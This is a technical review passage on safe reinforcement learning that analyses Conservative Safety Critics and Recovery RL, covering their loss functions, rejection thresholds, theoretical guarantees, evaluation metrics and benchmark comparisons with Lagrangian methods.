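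The experiments also depart from the theory, in which the critic estimates the risk of a policy that already avoids rejected actions. The team instead calculated the critic's training targets using actions from the unfiltered policy, because the early critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. They treated this pessimism as a problem, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately made their critic pessimistic.

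### How the conservative loss works

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic can have the wrong values as long as it ranks actions correctly, but a cost critic that underestimates risk may lead to an unsafe policy. Training makes these underestimates more likely to matter because it moves the policy towards actions with low estimated risk, including those whose estimates are too low.

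CSC doesn't require pretraining. As in SQRL, a failure ends the episode. To raise the critic's estimates, Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for agents that learn only from recorded data. The original method underestimates reward, so that agents aren't drawn to untried actions by overly optimistic estimates. CSC reverses the sign in order to overestimate risk. The critic minimises

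α·(−E_π[Q(s,a)] + E_D[Q(s,a)]) + ½·E_D[(Q(s,a) − y)²].

D is the replay buffer, E_D is an average over its logged states and actions, and E_π is an average over the same states with actions from the current policy. The target y is the right-hand side of the critic's Bellman equation. α sets the strength of the first term, which pushes estimates up for the policy's actions and down for the logged ones. The squared error keeps the estimates close to what the data support.

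For example, suppose a car can brake or swerve, and the target for both is 0.3. The buffer contains both actions equally often, but the current policy brakes 80% of the time. If the critic can set each estimate separately, the loss is lowest at

Q = y + α·(π/β − 1),

where π is how often the policy takes the action and β is how often it occurs in the buffer. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, braking gets 0.3 + 0.5 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.6 and swerving gets 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 0. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, well above 0.3.

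The critic therefore overestimates the average risk of the policy's actions, but it can underestimate the risk of a particular action. This matters because the program tests actions one at a time. In the example, swerving has an actual risk of 30% but an estimated risk of 0, so it would pass any threshold that isn't negative.

Overestimation also depends on how far the policy's actions differ from those in the buffer. If the policy chooses the same actions in the same proportions, the first part of the loss cancels out and the estimates stay at their targets. Rejected actions never reach the buffer, so the loss keeps raising their estimates and no direct evidence lowers them. As a result, the program may keep rejecting a harmless action that it once rejected by mistake.

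### The policy update

CSC uses the critic both to update the policy and to choose actions. The policy update is a Lagrangian method that maximises the reward advantage minus λ times the critic's cost advantage, subject to a limit χ on the probability of failing in an episode. The paper's appendix gives the update rule for λ with the wrong sign, apparently by mistake. As written, the rule would reduce the penalty for a policy that fails too often.

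A second limit restricts how much the policy can change in one update. The average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their probability distributions differ, must not exceed δ, set to 0.01 in the experiments. If an update is too large, the program shrinks it up to 20 times and keeps the old policy if that fails. Small updates help because the critic learned from earlier policies and may be wrong about a very different one.

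### The rejection threshold

CSC recalculates its threshold from the latest failure rate:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous batch. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the formula gives the following thresholds:

| Failure rate in the previous batch | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.0002 |

If the failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative, and no valid probability estimate can pass. The algorithm initially sets V equal to χ, so the threshold for the first batch is 0. Small batches also make the threshold erratic, because a single failure in a batch of 20 episodes, for example, gives a rate of 0.05.

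Even the positive thresholds are very strict. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, always at step 250, the true value of its first action is 0.01 × 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 0.0008. That is four times the threshold of 0.0002, so an accurate critic would reject the action even though the policy fails only a third as often as χ allows.

The agent samples up to 100 actions and, if all of them exceed the threshold, takes the one with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe what happens when some actions pass in two ways. In their pseudocode, the agent takes the first action that passes, but in their description of the practical version, it takes the passing action with the lowest estimate. If the agent draws all 100 samples, the threshold has no effect in the practical version, because the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate whether or not any action passes.

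In either version, an agent with such strict thresholds probably takes whichever of 100 sampled actions the critic rates safest much of the time. The policy still affects the agent's behavior because all of the samples come from it.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 is meant to bound the failure probability of the new policy after each update. It states that, with high probability,

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

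Here ζ is the error in estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term accounts for the change in policy, which may take the agent to states it rarely visited before. In that term, ε_C is the largest change in failure risk, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one.

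With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001 × ε_C, or about 1,400 ε_C. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is only informative if it is below 1. With χ = 0.03 and with ζ and Δ both zero, that requires ε_C to be less than 0.97/1,400, or about 0.0007. One action from the new policy would then have to change the risk by less than about 0.07 percentage points in every state. A much larger change seems plausible when a walking robot is about to lose its balance.

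The KL limit isn't strict enough to prevent such changes. It applies to the average over states, so the policy can change more in some states than in others. Even if it applied to every state separately, the standard inequality used in the proof would allow ε_C to be as high as 0.07, which would make the last term almost 100.

Each 0.01 of overestimation, Δ, subtracts 1 from the bound. If ζ is zero, the bound falls to χ when Δ is 14 times ε_C. For ε_C = 0.07, Δ would have to be about 1, which is nearly the whole range of possible probabilities. Bharadhwaj and colleagues can't calculate ε_C before an update, so they use an upper limit of 2, and Δ would then have to exceed 28. But they also cap the critic's estimates at 1. If the estimates are at least 0, Δ can't be more than 2.

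A large Δ can instead make the bound negative, which is impossible for a probability. With ε_C = 0.001 and Δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.03 − 5 + 1.4 = −3.57, so the constraint that the proof starts from can't hold with that much overestimation. The authors say that in practice no action would pass the threshold and the agent would stop acting. They limit the number of samples to 100 to avoid this. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, but say it holds for most of training in their experiments.

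The theorem and the experiments may also refer to different quantities. The main text describes V as the probability of failing at any point in an episode, but the inequality behind the proof applies to discounted totals. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 400 has only 0.018 times the weight of one at the start.

### Theorems 2 and 3

Theorem 2, which concerns reward, is supposed to show that the safety constraint hardly slows learning, but it includes a term proportional to the average value of λ during training. The authors argue that the sum of λ over training is bounded because λ strictly decreases. In a Lagrangian method, however, λ rises whenever the policy exceeds the limit. If λ settles at a positive value, the term doesn't shrink with further training.

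Theorem 3 bounds the total number of failures during training. If χ decreases in proportion to 1/√t, the total after T steps is at most proportional to √(|S||A|T), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For example, if a grid world has 100 states and 4 actions, and the constant of proportionality is 1, the limit is 20,000 failures after 1 million steps and 40,000 after 4 million. Failures continue but become less frequent, which is what the authors mean by "sublinear" growth.

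This result doesn't carry over directly to robots, because their states and actions are continuous. The proof relies on the agent visiting the same pairs of states and actions repeatedly, so that its errors shrink, but a robot may never be in exactly the same state twice. Its joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values, which also makes the bound infinite.

Dividing the values into cells helps little. The walking robot in the experiments has 18 degrees of freedom, and ten cells for each would make 10¹⁸ states, even without counting speeds. The bound would then exceed the number of training steps until the robot had taken more than 10¹⁸ steps. A useful bound for continuous tasks would need another assumption, such as that similar states have similar risks.

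The theorem's proof has two other conditions. The overestimation must outweigh the last term of Theorem 1 over the course of training, the same demanding requirement as before. χ must also decrease, but the experiments used fixed values.

### The original experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with four seeds and episodes of 500 steps:

| Task | What counts as a catastrophic failure |
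|---|---|
| Point robot crosses a maze with traps | The robot has spent 25 steps in traps |
| Car crosses a maze with traps | The same |
| Panda robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | The block topples |
| Panda arm pushes a block within a boundary | The block's centre leaves a region of 15 by 35 cm |
| Laikago, a four-legged robot, walks as fast as possible | The robot falls |

The car task is adapted from Safety Gym but counts violations differently. A car that spent 24 steps in traps in every episode would have no failures in this task, but in Safety Gym its cost rate would be 24/500 = 0.048, almost twice the rate the usual limit allows. The Laikago task was so difficult that the team started every method from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

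The original tests compared CSC with four other methods: TRPO, which is an unconstrained learner; TRPO with a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure; CPO; and Q-ensembles. Q-ensembles also used a safety critic, but its conservatism came from disagreement among 20 networks instead of a conservative loss.

CSC had fewer failures per episode than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards, even compared with the unconstrained learner. CPO and Q-ensembles also came close to zero failures eventually, so CSC's main advantage was reaching that level much earlier.

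"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" reports a reduction in failure rates of "up to 50%" compared with earlier methods, which is the largest improvement, not the average. The paper presents its results, including the cumulative failures in the appendix, as learning curves rather than tables, so readers can't calculate an exact total for each method. The captions also give different values of χ for the comparison, 0.03 in the main text and 0.05 in the appendix.

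In further tests, a lower χ led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with χ = 0, the agent had "quite a few" failures, which the team attributes mainly to the critic's inaccuracy early in training. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. If the agent starts without data, this design makes some failures unavoidable, because the critic needs examples of failure to learn to predict it.

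In an appendix experiment, the team tested whether offline data can prevent some of these early failures. They gave each method 1,000 recorded transitions from the car task, about two episodes' worth, with labels showing whether the car was in a trap. All the methods improved, and CSC had significantly fewer failures than before. However, the labels identified every trap directly, whereas the normal signal came only after 25 steps in traps. The improvement may therefore be due to more informative labels as well as to having data in advance.

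In another test on the car task, the critic learned from a penalty for each step in a trap, which is the signal in the paper closest to Safety Gym's cost. The authors consider this setting easier because the agent gets a warning before a failure. CSC again had fewer failures than the other methods.

Neither the main text nor the appendix compares CSC with a plain Lagrangian method. The closest comparison is with CPO, which was much worse than PPO-Lagrangian at meeting the cost limit in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym tests. CSC's lower number of failures than CPO is therefore weak evidence that it is better than Lagrangian methods in general.

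The experiments also don't show which part of CSC caused the improvement. CSC combines a conservative critic, rejection of risky actions and a Lagrangian update, and the paper doesn't report results with any one of them removed. The team tried α values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and found nearly the same performance with each. In the earlier example, these values would raise the estimate for braking by 0.03, 0.3 and 3 before the cap. If such large differences in conservatism hardly matter, rejection and the Lagrangian update may account for most of the benefit.

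### Is a conservative critic better than a plain one?

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, provide a comparison that the original paper lacks. They tested a plain and a conservative safety critic on six tasks, four of them from Safety-Gymnasium, along with DDPG, an off-policy learner that they used as the base agent. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode:

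| Task and cost limit | Plain critic: reward | Plain critic: cost | Conservative critic: reward | Conservative critic: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 | 1.02 | 6.56 | 1.03 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 | 5.65 | 8.65 | 5.28 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 | 5.96 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 | 4.04 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 | 3.18 | −1.53 | 3.91 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 | 0.32 | 4.13 | 2.71 |

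The conservative critic had a lower cost on only two tasks, CarGoal2 and CarButton1, and a higher reward on four. This doesn't fit Bethell and colleagues' own summary that conservative critics reduce costs further but often harm performance. The results also varied widely. On CarGoal2, for example, the costs were 5.65 ± 2.00 and 5.28 ± 1.44, so the difference may be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the weaknesses of conservative critics to overestimation, which can flatten the differences between actions. A policy learns from how the estimated cost changes when its action changes slightly. If every action near a hazard has a similarly high estimate, the policy can't learn which way to steer. The researchers compared each critic's map of costs in CarGoal2 with the true map. The error in the map's slopes was 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.58 for the plain one. However, the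 conservative critic separated safe areas from unsafe ones better, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.09. A conservative critic may therefore be more useful for rejecting actions than for training a policy, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

Their own method is conservative mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five of the six tasks and a higher reward on four. *Don't Trade Off Safety* also links caution to uncertainty. It trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average estimate. *Safety Modulation* (2025) does the opposite of CSC by penalising large estimates, to prevent the critic from overestimating risk.

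*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still uses conservative cost estimates. Its method was safer than other methods on speed-limit and driving tasks, but its advantage was smaller on navigation tasks, where unsafe events are rare and cost estimates are heavily biased.

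## How does Recovery RL work, and what did the original tests show?

Recovery RL trains one policy to do the task and another only to lower the risk estimated by a safety critic. When the critic's estimate for the task policy's action is too high, the recovery policy takes over. SQRL and CSC also reject actions that look too risky, but they have to pick a replacement from the same policy's samples, all of which may be dangerous. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' tests, Recovery RL usually had more successes per violation than Lagrangian methods with a similar critic. However, a few violations can change this ratio a lot, and on a surgical robot the critic failed to predict the violations that occurred.

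### Pretraining on deliberate violations

The critic and the recovery policy first train offline on recorded transitions that include deliberate violations. The recordings only need to show ways to break the constraint, not how to do the task. For the navigation tasks and the robot, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks in which a gripper picks up a block, a simple controller moved the gripper towards the block, with random noise added near the block to make accidents more likely.

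The table shows how many of the recorded transitions contained a violation in each of the team's seven main tasks:

| Task | What counts as a violation | Offline transitions | With a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | A point hits an obstacle or boundary | 8,000 | 455 (5.7%) |
| Navigation 2 | The same | 8,000 | 778 (9.7%) |
| Maze | A point hits a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 (11.6%) |
| Image Maze | The same, with images as the only input | 20,000 | 3,466 (17.3%) |
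| Object Extraction | Any block tips by 15 degrees or more | 20,000 | 363 (1.8%) |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | The same, or a collision with a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 (4.5%) |
| Surgical robot | The instrument touches an obstacle | 6,000 | 649 (10.8%) |

As in the SQRL tests, the results leave out these early violations. Several transitions may belong to the same accident, but a fair count of the method's total violations would include them.

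In an early preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a person can limit the harm from such violations, for example by carefully tipping over a glass so that the robot doesn't have to learn by knocking it off a table. This is reasonable for a glass, but not for an accident too harmful to stage even once.

### The switch

During training, the task policy proposes an action at every step, and the program executes

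a = a_task if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and a = a_rec otherwise,

where Q is the critic's estimate, ε is the risk threshold and a_rec is the recovery policy's action. The program doesn't compare a_rec with the threshold. If the recovery policy also chooses a dangerous action, the agent takes it.

The critic evaluates the action as well as the state, so recovery can begin before the agent takes a dangerous step. The researchers mention a simpler critic that evaluates only states, but recovery would then start only after the agent had reached a dangerous state.

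The task policy learns with SAC from the reward alone, with no penalty for risk. Recovery RL uses a separate policy for safety because the two objectives can conflict. In the preprint's example of a narrow passage, the reward pulls the agent in while a risk penalty pushes it away, and a single policy trained on both may learn to pass through neither safely nor quickly.

The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn during the task, from the offline data and the actions the agent actually takes. The critic has two networks, and the program uses the higher of their estimates. This makes the critic slightly pessimistic, but unlike CSC's critic, it has no term designed to raise its estimates.

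### Model-free and model-based recovery

The team built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that outputs one action for each state. Training adjusts the network to output actions that the critic gives lower estimates, so the policy depends entirely on how the critic ranks actions in the current state.

The model-based version also learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. At each step, the program uses this model to simulate sequences of actions and looks for the one that minimises

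E[Σ Q(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})], summed from i = 0 to H.

The planning horizon, H, was between 5 and 15 steps. For tasks without images, the program tries 400 sequences, uses the best 40 to generate new ones, and repeats this for five rounds. The agent takes the first action of the chosen plan, and the program plans again if the next step also needs recovery.

The researchers suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. Suppose the gripper can push past a block or pull back, and the critic wrongly rates pushing as less risky, with a risk of 0.2 compared to 0.3 for pulling back. The model-free policy learns to push. The planner also adds the critic's estimates for the next two steps. If those are 0.6 and 0.8 after pushing but 0.1 and 0 after pulling back, the totals are 1.6 and 0.4, so the planner pulls back. This only works if the learned model predicts the next states well enough.

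### Relabelling

When the recovery policy takes over, the agent takes a different action from the one the task policy proposed. To train the task policy, Recovery RL records the outcome under the proposed action, as if the agent had taken it. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling.

For example, suppose a wall stands between a robot and its goal. The task policy proposes moving forward because its estimated total reward is −10, compared with −12 for moving sideways. The recovery policy backs the robot away instead, and the actual total reward is −15. With relabelling, the program records −15 for "forward". After enough such attempts, the estimate for "forward" falls below −12 and the task policy proposes moving sideways. Without relabelling, the program records −15 for "backward". The estimate for "forward" stays at −10 because the program never records a result for that action,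 so the task policy keeps proposing it.

In the team's test on Object Extraction, the agent rarely completed the task without relabelling, even though off-policy learners such as SAC can in principle learn from actions that another policy chose. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states that an on-policy learner must store its own proposed action when a safety filter overrides it, whereas an off-policy learner may store the safe action instead and treat the filter as an expert. But a recovery policy is trained without the task reward, so it is not an expert at the task, and its actions mostly show the learner how to retreat.

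Relabelling treats the recovery policy as part of the environment. The task policy learns as if moving forward near a wall resulted in moving backward. If the critic and the recovery policy stopped changing after pretraining, this environment would follow fixed rules, and any standard result about the learning algorithm would apply. In Recovery RL both keep changing, and the researchers leave formal guarantees to future work.

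The modified environment can also make the reward critic less informative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions then have the same replacement and therefore the same outcome. A reward critic that learns from these outcomes assigns them all the same value, so its values don't show which way to change the action. Markgraf and colleagues call such a critic "flat-lining".

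The problem could be worse in Recovery RL, although they didn't study it. A filter that picks the nearest safe action still responds to some changes in the task policy's proposed action, but the recovery policy's action depends only on the state. Every rejected proposal in a given state therefore has the same result on average. The task policy can only discover a better action by proposing one that the critic accepts, and SAC's random exploration makes this possible.

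According to Markgraf and colleagues, the usual way to teach an agent to avoid interventions by a safety filter is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, often in proportion to how far it moved the action. Recovery RL has no such penalty, so its task policy learns to avoid intervention only because retreating delays its progress. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent trained this way may come to rely on the filter and perform badly without it, so Recovery RL's filter, the recovery policy, should stay in place after training.

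In the maze task, the agent still learns to reach the goal. Thananjeyan and colleagues report on their project page that it first heads straight for the goal and bounces back and forth as the recovery policy keeps it off the walls. Later it reaches the goal with occasional help, and by the end of training it rarely triggers recovery.

### How early does recovery start?

The discount factor and the threshold determine how early recovery can start, because an action that is certain to cause a violation k steps later has a value of γᵏ. In Navigation 1, with γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, recovery can start at most five steps before a collision, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. In Maze, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, it can start at most two steps before, because 0.5² is 0.25 and 0.5³ is 0.125.

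The same calculation for all seven tasks gives:

| Task | Recovery policy | γ | Threshold | Earliest start, in steps before a certain violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Both | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | Both | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze | Both | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Image Maze | Model-free | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Image Maze | Model-based | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Object Extraction | Model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
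| Object Extraction | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Moving obstacle | Model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Moving obstacle | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Surgical robot | Model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

A few steps are enough only if the agent can change course quickly. In the first two navigation tasks, each action directly sets how far the point moves, so it can turn away from an obstacle almost at once. A heavy vehicle that needs ten steps to brake would hit the obstacle under any of these settings.

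A higher discount factor would make recovery start earlier. But when the researchers plotted the critic's estimates around obstacles, they found that too high a discount factor spread high estimates so widely that the critic barely distinguished safe areas from dangerous ones.

The thresholds also allow many actions that are dangerous but not certain to fail. An action with a 1% chance of immediate failure and no later risk has a value of 0.008 in Navigation 1 and 0.005 in Maze, well below both thresholds. In Navigation 1, even a 37% chance of immediate failure would be allowed, since 0.8 × 0.37 is just under the threshold of 0.3. As with SQRL, small risks add up. At a 1% risk per step, the estimate in Navigation 1 stays at about 0.04, but the agent has a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps.

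These values assume a perfectly accurate critic. Such a critic would trigger recovery later as the recovery policy improved, because it estimates the risk under both policies combined. If the recovery policy can reliably turn the robot away one step from a wall, driving towards the wall from three steps away is not risky, so the critic would trigger recovery only at the last moment. The agent would then have more freedom but less margin for error in the critic or the recovery policy.

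### How the tests worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues designed or adapted the six simulated tasks and ran every method with ten random seeds. In every task, a violation ended the episode, so each episode had at most one. In Object Extraction, a gripper has to lift a red block from among others without tipping any of them. This task is hard to learn from scratch, so every method first trained its reward estimates on 1,000 transitions from successful demonstrations.

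The seventh task used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms and relatively imprecise controls. It had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided only by images from an overhead camera. The team ran each method three times on this task.

They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five safe methods:

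- a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each violation,
- a plain Lagrangian method,
- SQRL,
- RCPO, a Lagrangian method that subtracts the weighted risk estimate from the reward,
- RSPO, which penalises risk with a weight that decreases to zero during training.

The last four methods each had a critic pretrained on the same offline data as Recovery RL's, so differences in results mostly reflect how each method uses its critic.

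However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of using two policies. Model-based recovery uses a learned model of the environment, which the other methods lack. The team also chose γ and the threshold to suit Recovery RL, then used them for the other methods. On Object Extraction, the other methods used the model-free version's γ of 0.75 and threshold of 0.25, while the model-based version used 0.85 and 0.35. Its critic could therefore identify an inevitable violation six steps ahead instead of four. Any advantage of the model-based version on this task may come partly from the model or the earlier warning.

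### The ratio of successes to violations

The team's main measure is

(successes + 1)/(violations + 1),

where both numbers count everything since the start of training on the task. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. They tuned all methods to maximise this ratio.

When violations are rare, each one has a large effect. Suppose four agents each complete the task 500 times:

| Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|
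| 0 | 501 |
| 1 | 250.5 |
| 4 | 100.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

The agent with no violations scores five times as high as the agent with four, but reducing violations from 100 to 96 would only raise the ratio from 5.0 to 5.2. A method described as five times as good as another could therefore have four fewer violations or several hundred fewer.

The ratio can also favour an agent that achieves little. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, slightly more than the agent with 500 successes and four violations. An agent that never moves scores 1, more than an agent with 50 successes and 60 violations, which scores 0.84. Whether these rankings make sense depends on how harmful a violation is, which the ratio doesn't include.

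Averaging the ratio over seeds adds another distortion. Nine runs with 500 successes and five violations each would all score 83.5. A tenth run with 500 successes and no violations would score 501 and raise the average to about 125, 50% above the score of the other nine. The number of seeds therefore matters more for this measure than for a simple count of violations.

### Results

In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Both versions of Recovery RL were well ahead on the three navigation tasks and on Image Maze. The other methods often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL but had many more violations.

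On the two Object Extraction tasks, only the model-based version was clearly ahead. The researchers write that the model-free version did "not perform nearly as well", so their claim to outperform the next best method in every task holds only for the better of the two versions. The model-free version, which provides the cleaner comparison with Lagrangian methods, had its strongest results on the simpler tasks of steering a point past obstacles.

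The separate counts are more informative than the ratio. On Object Extraction without the moving obstacle, the model-based version had the most successes and the fewest violations, so it would rank first under any sensible weighting of the two. With the moving obstacle, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the next best method but was safer, so the ranking depends on how one weighs success against safety.

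The preprint, which used three seeds, claimed that Recovery RL was 2 to 80 times as good as the next best method. In a later version with ten seeds, the upper figure fell to 20. The researchers had also changed some settings, including the threshold for Navigation 2, so the extra seeds may not explain the whole drop. The lower figure stayed at 2 and is probably the safer summary.

The published paper claims a threefold advantage for Recovery RL on the surgical robot, but the team compared it with only two other methods there, the unconstrained learner and the plain Lagrangian method. The preprint claimed a twelvefold advantage on a different task, in which the robot had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of its workspace instead of physical obstacles. Because the tasks differ, the lower published figure doesn't show that the advantage shrank. Both figures come from only three runs per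 method, too few for a precise estimate.

### Which parts matter?

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of Recovery RL one at a time and tested each version on Object Extraction. Apart from relabelling, pretraining mattered most. The agent did much worse without it, but performance fell much less when the critic and the recovery policy were pretrained and then frozen.

On this task, the agent learned most of what it needed to know about danger from the deliberate violations. An agent without such data would have to learn from its own accidents, as CSC does by default. The results might also differ if the dangers changed after pretraining, since online updates would have more to correct.

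Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of the full 20,000, and got significantly worse only with fewer. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full one, about 18 of its transitions contained a violation. That is encouraging for tasks where violations are damaging, but the team tested smaller datasets only on Object Extraction, where the accidents are all fairly similar and the gripper is close to the blocks in the data.

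The researchers also varied the settings on this task and found Recovery RL less sensitive to them than the methods based on penalties.

### Where Recovery RL fails

A violation under Recovery RL can happen in two ways. Either the critic's estimate stays below the threshold and the task policy causes the accident, or recovery starts but doesn't prevent it. The team reported the share of violations that happened with recovery already active:

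| Task | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In Object Extraction, the critic almost always identified the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avert it. The recovery policy may not be at fault, because the critic's estimate might cross the threshold only when the block is already tipping. Even a perfect recovery policy would then be too late, but the team's count would still attribute the violation to recovery. A better recovery policy, a lower threshold or a higher discount factor could each help, and the percentages don't show which would.

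With the moving obstacle, the critic missed a much larger share of the violations, almost three quarters in the model-based version. In the surgical robot's obstacle task, it missed all of them, so recovery was inactive at every violation, although the threshold of 0.05 was among the lowest in the study. The researchers conclude that the critic's quality was the main limitation in this task. The critic had to estimate risk from small camera images, after training on 649 recorded transitions with a violation.

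Some of these percentages are uncertain. In the preprint, recovery was active in 94% and 83% of violations with the moving obstacle, but in only 19% and 17% in Image Maze. The researchers therefore blamed the critic for most failures in Image Maze, whereas the published figures suggest that recovery was more often the problem. The published table and its caption also disagree about the two simplest navigation tasks. According to the caption, Recovery RL never violated the constraint in Navigation 2, but the table lists recovery as active in 100% of the model-based version's violations.

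The researchers find it encouraging that recovery was usually active when violations occurred. They suggest that where a recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could call a human supervisor instead. In Object Extraction, the supervisor would have to react within about six steps of the robot's control program, unless the robot could stop safely and wait. On the surgical robot, the critic would not have called a supervisor before any of the recorded violations.

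## Do critic-based methods beat Lagrangian methods on the shared benchmarks?

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL usually had more successes per violation than Lagrangian methods, but they had designed or adapted the tasks themselves. On the shared benchmarks, the result depends on pretraining. After pretraining on data that contained violations, Recovery RL had far fewer violations than a Lagrangian method during training on Safety Gym tasks. Without pretraining, it had more violations than a Lagrangian method on two driving tasks. By the end of training, the Lagrangian policies were safer in most of these tests.

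### The studies and their set-ups

Two studies compare Recovery RL with a Lagrangian method on a shared suite. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Recovery RL and their own variant, DEA-RRL, on Safety Gym in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. A different team, Zhang and colleagues, included Recovery RL in SafeRL-Kit.

Two later studies compare newer methods with Lagrangian baselines at a cost limit of zero, mostly on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) presents a method whose main version has no critic. Rao and colleagues present JointSAC, which combines the estimates of reward and safety in one function.

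None of the four studies tested conservative safety critics (CSC), so they provide no direct evidence on whether CSC beats a Lagrangian method.

| Study | Tasks | Training steps | Seeds | Limit | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, DEA-RRL | 5 in Safety Gym | 2 million recorded transitions, then online training | Number not stated | Threshold set separately for each method | An episode that ends in an unsafe event |
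| Zhang and colleagues, SafeRL-Kit | SpeedLimit and MetaDrive | 500,000 and 1 million | 5 | 0.1, on discounted cost | An unsafe step |
| Wagner and colleagues, SB-TRPO | 7 in Safety-Gymnasium | 20 million | 5 | 0 | An unsafe step |
| Rao and colleagues, JointSAC | 8 in Safety-Gymnasium, 3 in Gymnasium | 5 million | 5 | 0 | An unsafe step or a fall |

Costs from different rows of this table can't be compared, so comparisons between methods are only reliable within a study. In the DEA-RRL tests, an episode ends when the robot drives into a hazard, so that counts as one violation. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, every step the robot spends in a hazard counts. SB-TRPO and JointSAC were both tested on a Hopper velocity task, but in the JointSAC tests an adversary also pushed the robot.

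### Recovery RL with pretraining

The DEA-RRL tests used two simple navigation environments, StaticEnv and DynamicEnv, and the standard level 1 Goal tasks with the Point, Car and Doggo robots. Ending the episode at the first violation suits Recovery RL because the equation for its critic assumes that episodes end there.

The Lagrangian baseline was worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). Its cost critic estimates the distribution of future cost, and the multiplier applies to the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, instead of the average of all outcomes. WCSAC learned from scratch, while Recovery RL and DEA-RRL first trained on two million recorded transitions, half from the replay buffer of an unconstrained SAC agent and half from random actions.

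Each cell in the table gives the number of violations during training, the share of 500 test episodes with a violation, and the average reward in those episodes:

| Task | SAC, unconstrained | WCSAC, Lagrangian | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 / 4.3% / 2.8 | 1,453 / 0.8% / 2.9 | 311 / 3.8% / 2.8 | 119 / 2.3% / 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 / 51.9% / 17.4 | 1,451 / 6.9% / 19.0 | 92 / 0% / 7.5 | 86 / 1.8% / 20.8 |
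| PointGoal1 | 12,375 / 75.3% / 12.6 | 5,739 / 5.5% / 7.8 | 408 / 7.8% / 1.2 | 236 / 3.5% / 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 / 73.0% / 16.7 | 6,199 / 3.5% / 18.7 | 1,006 / 4.3% / 1.8 | 786 / 9.1% / 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 / 90.8% / 17.0 | 10,825 / 1.3% / 1.1 | 546 / 22.0% / 7.0 | 706 / 4.8% / 7.0 |

WCSAC had 5 to 20 times as many violations during training as Recovery RL. But its final policy was safer on every task except DynamicEnv, and it earned more reward on every task except DoggoGoal1. On CarGoal1, Recovery RL earned a reward of only 1.8, compared with WCSAC's 18.7.

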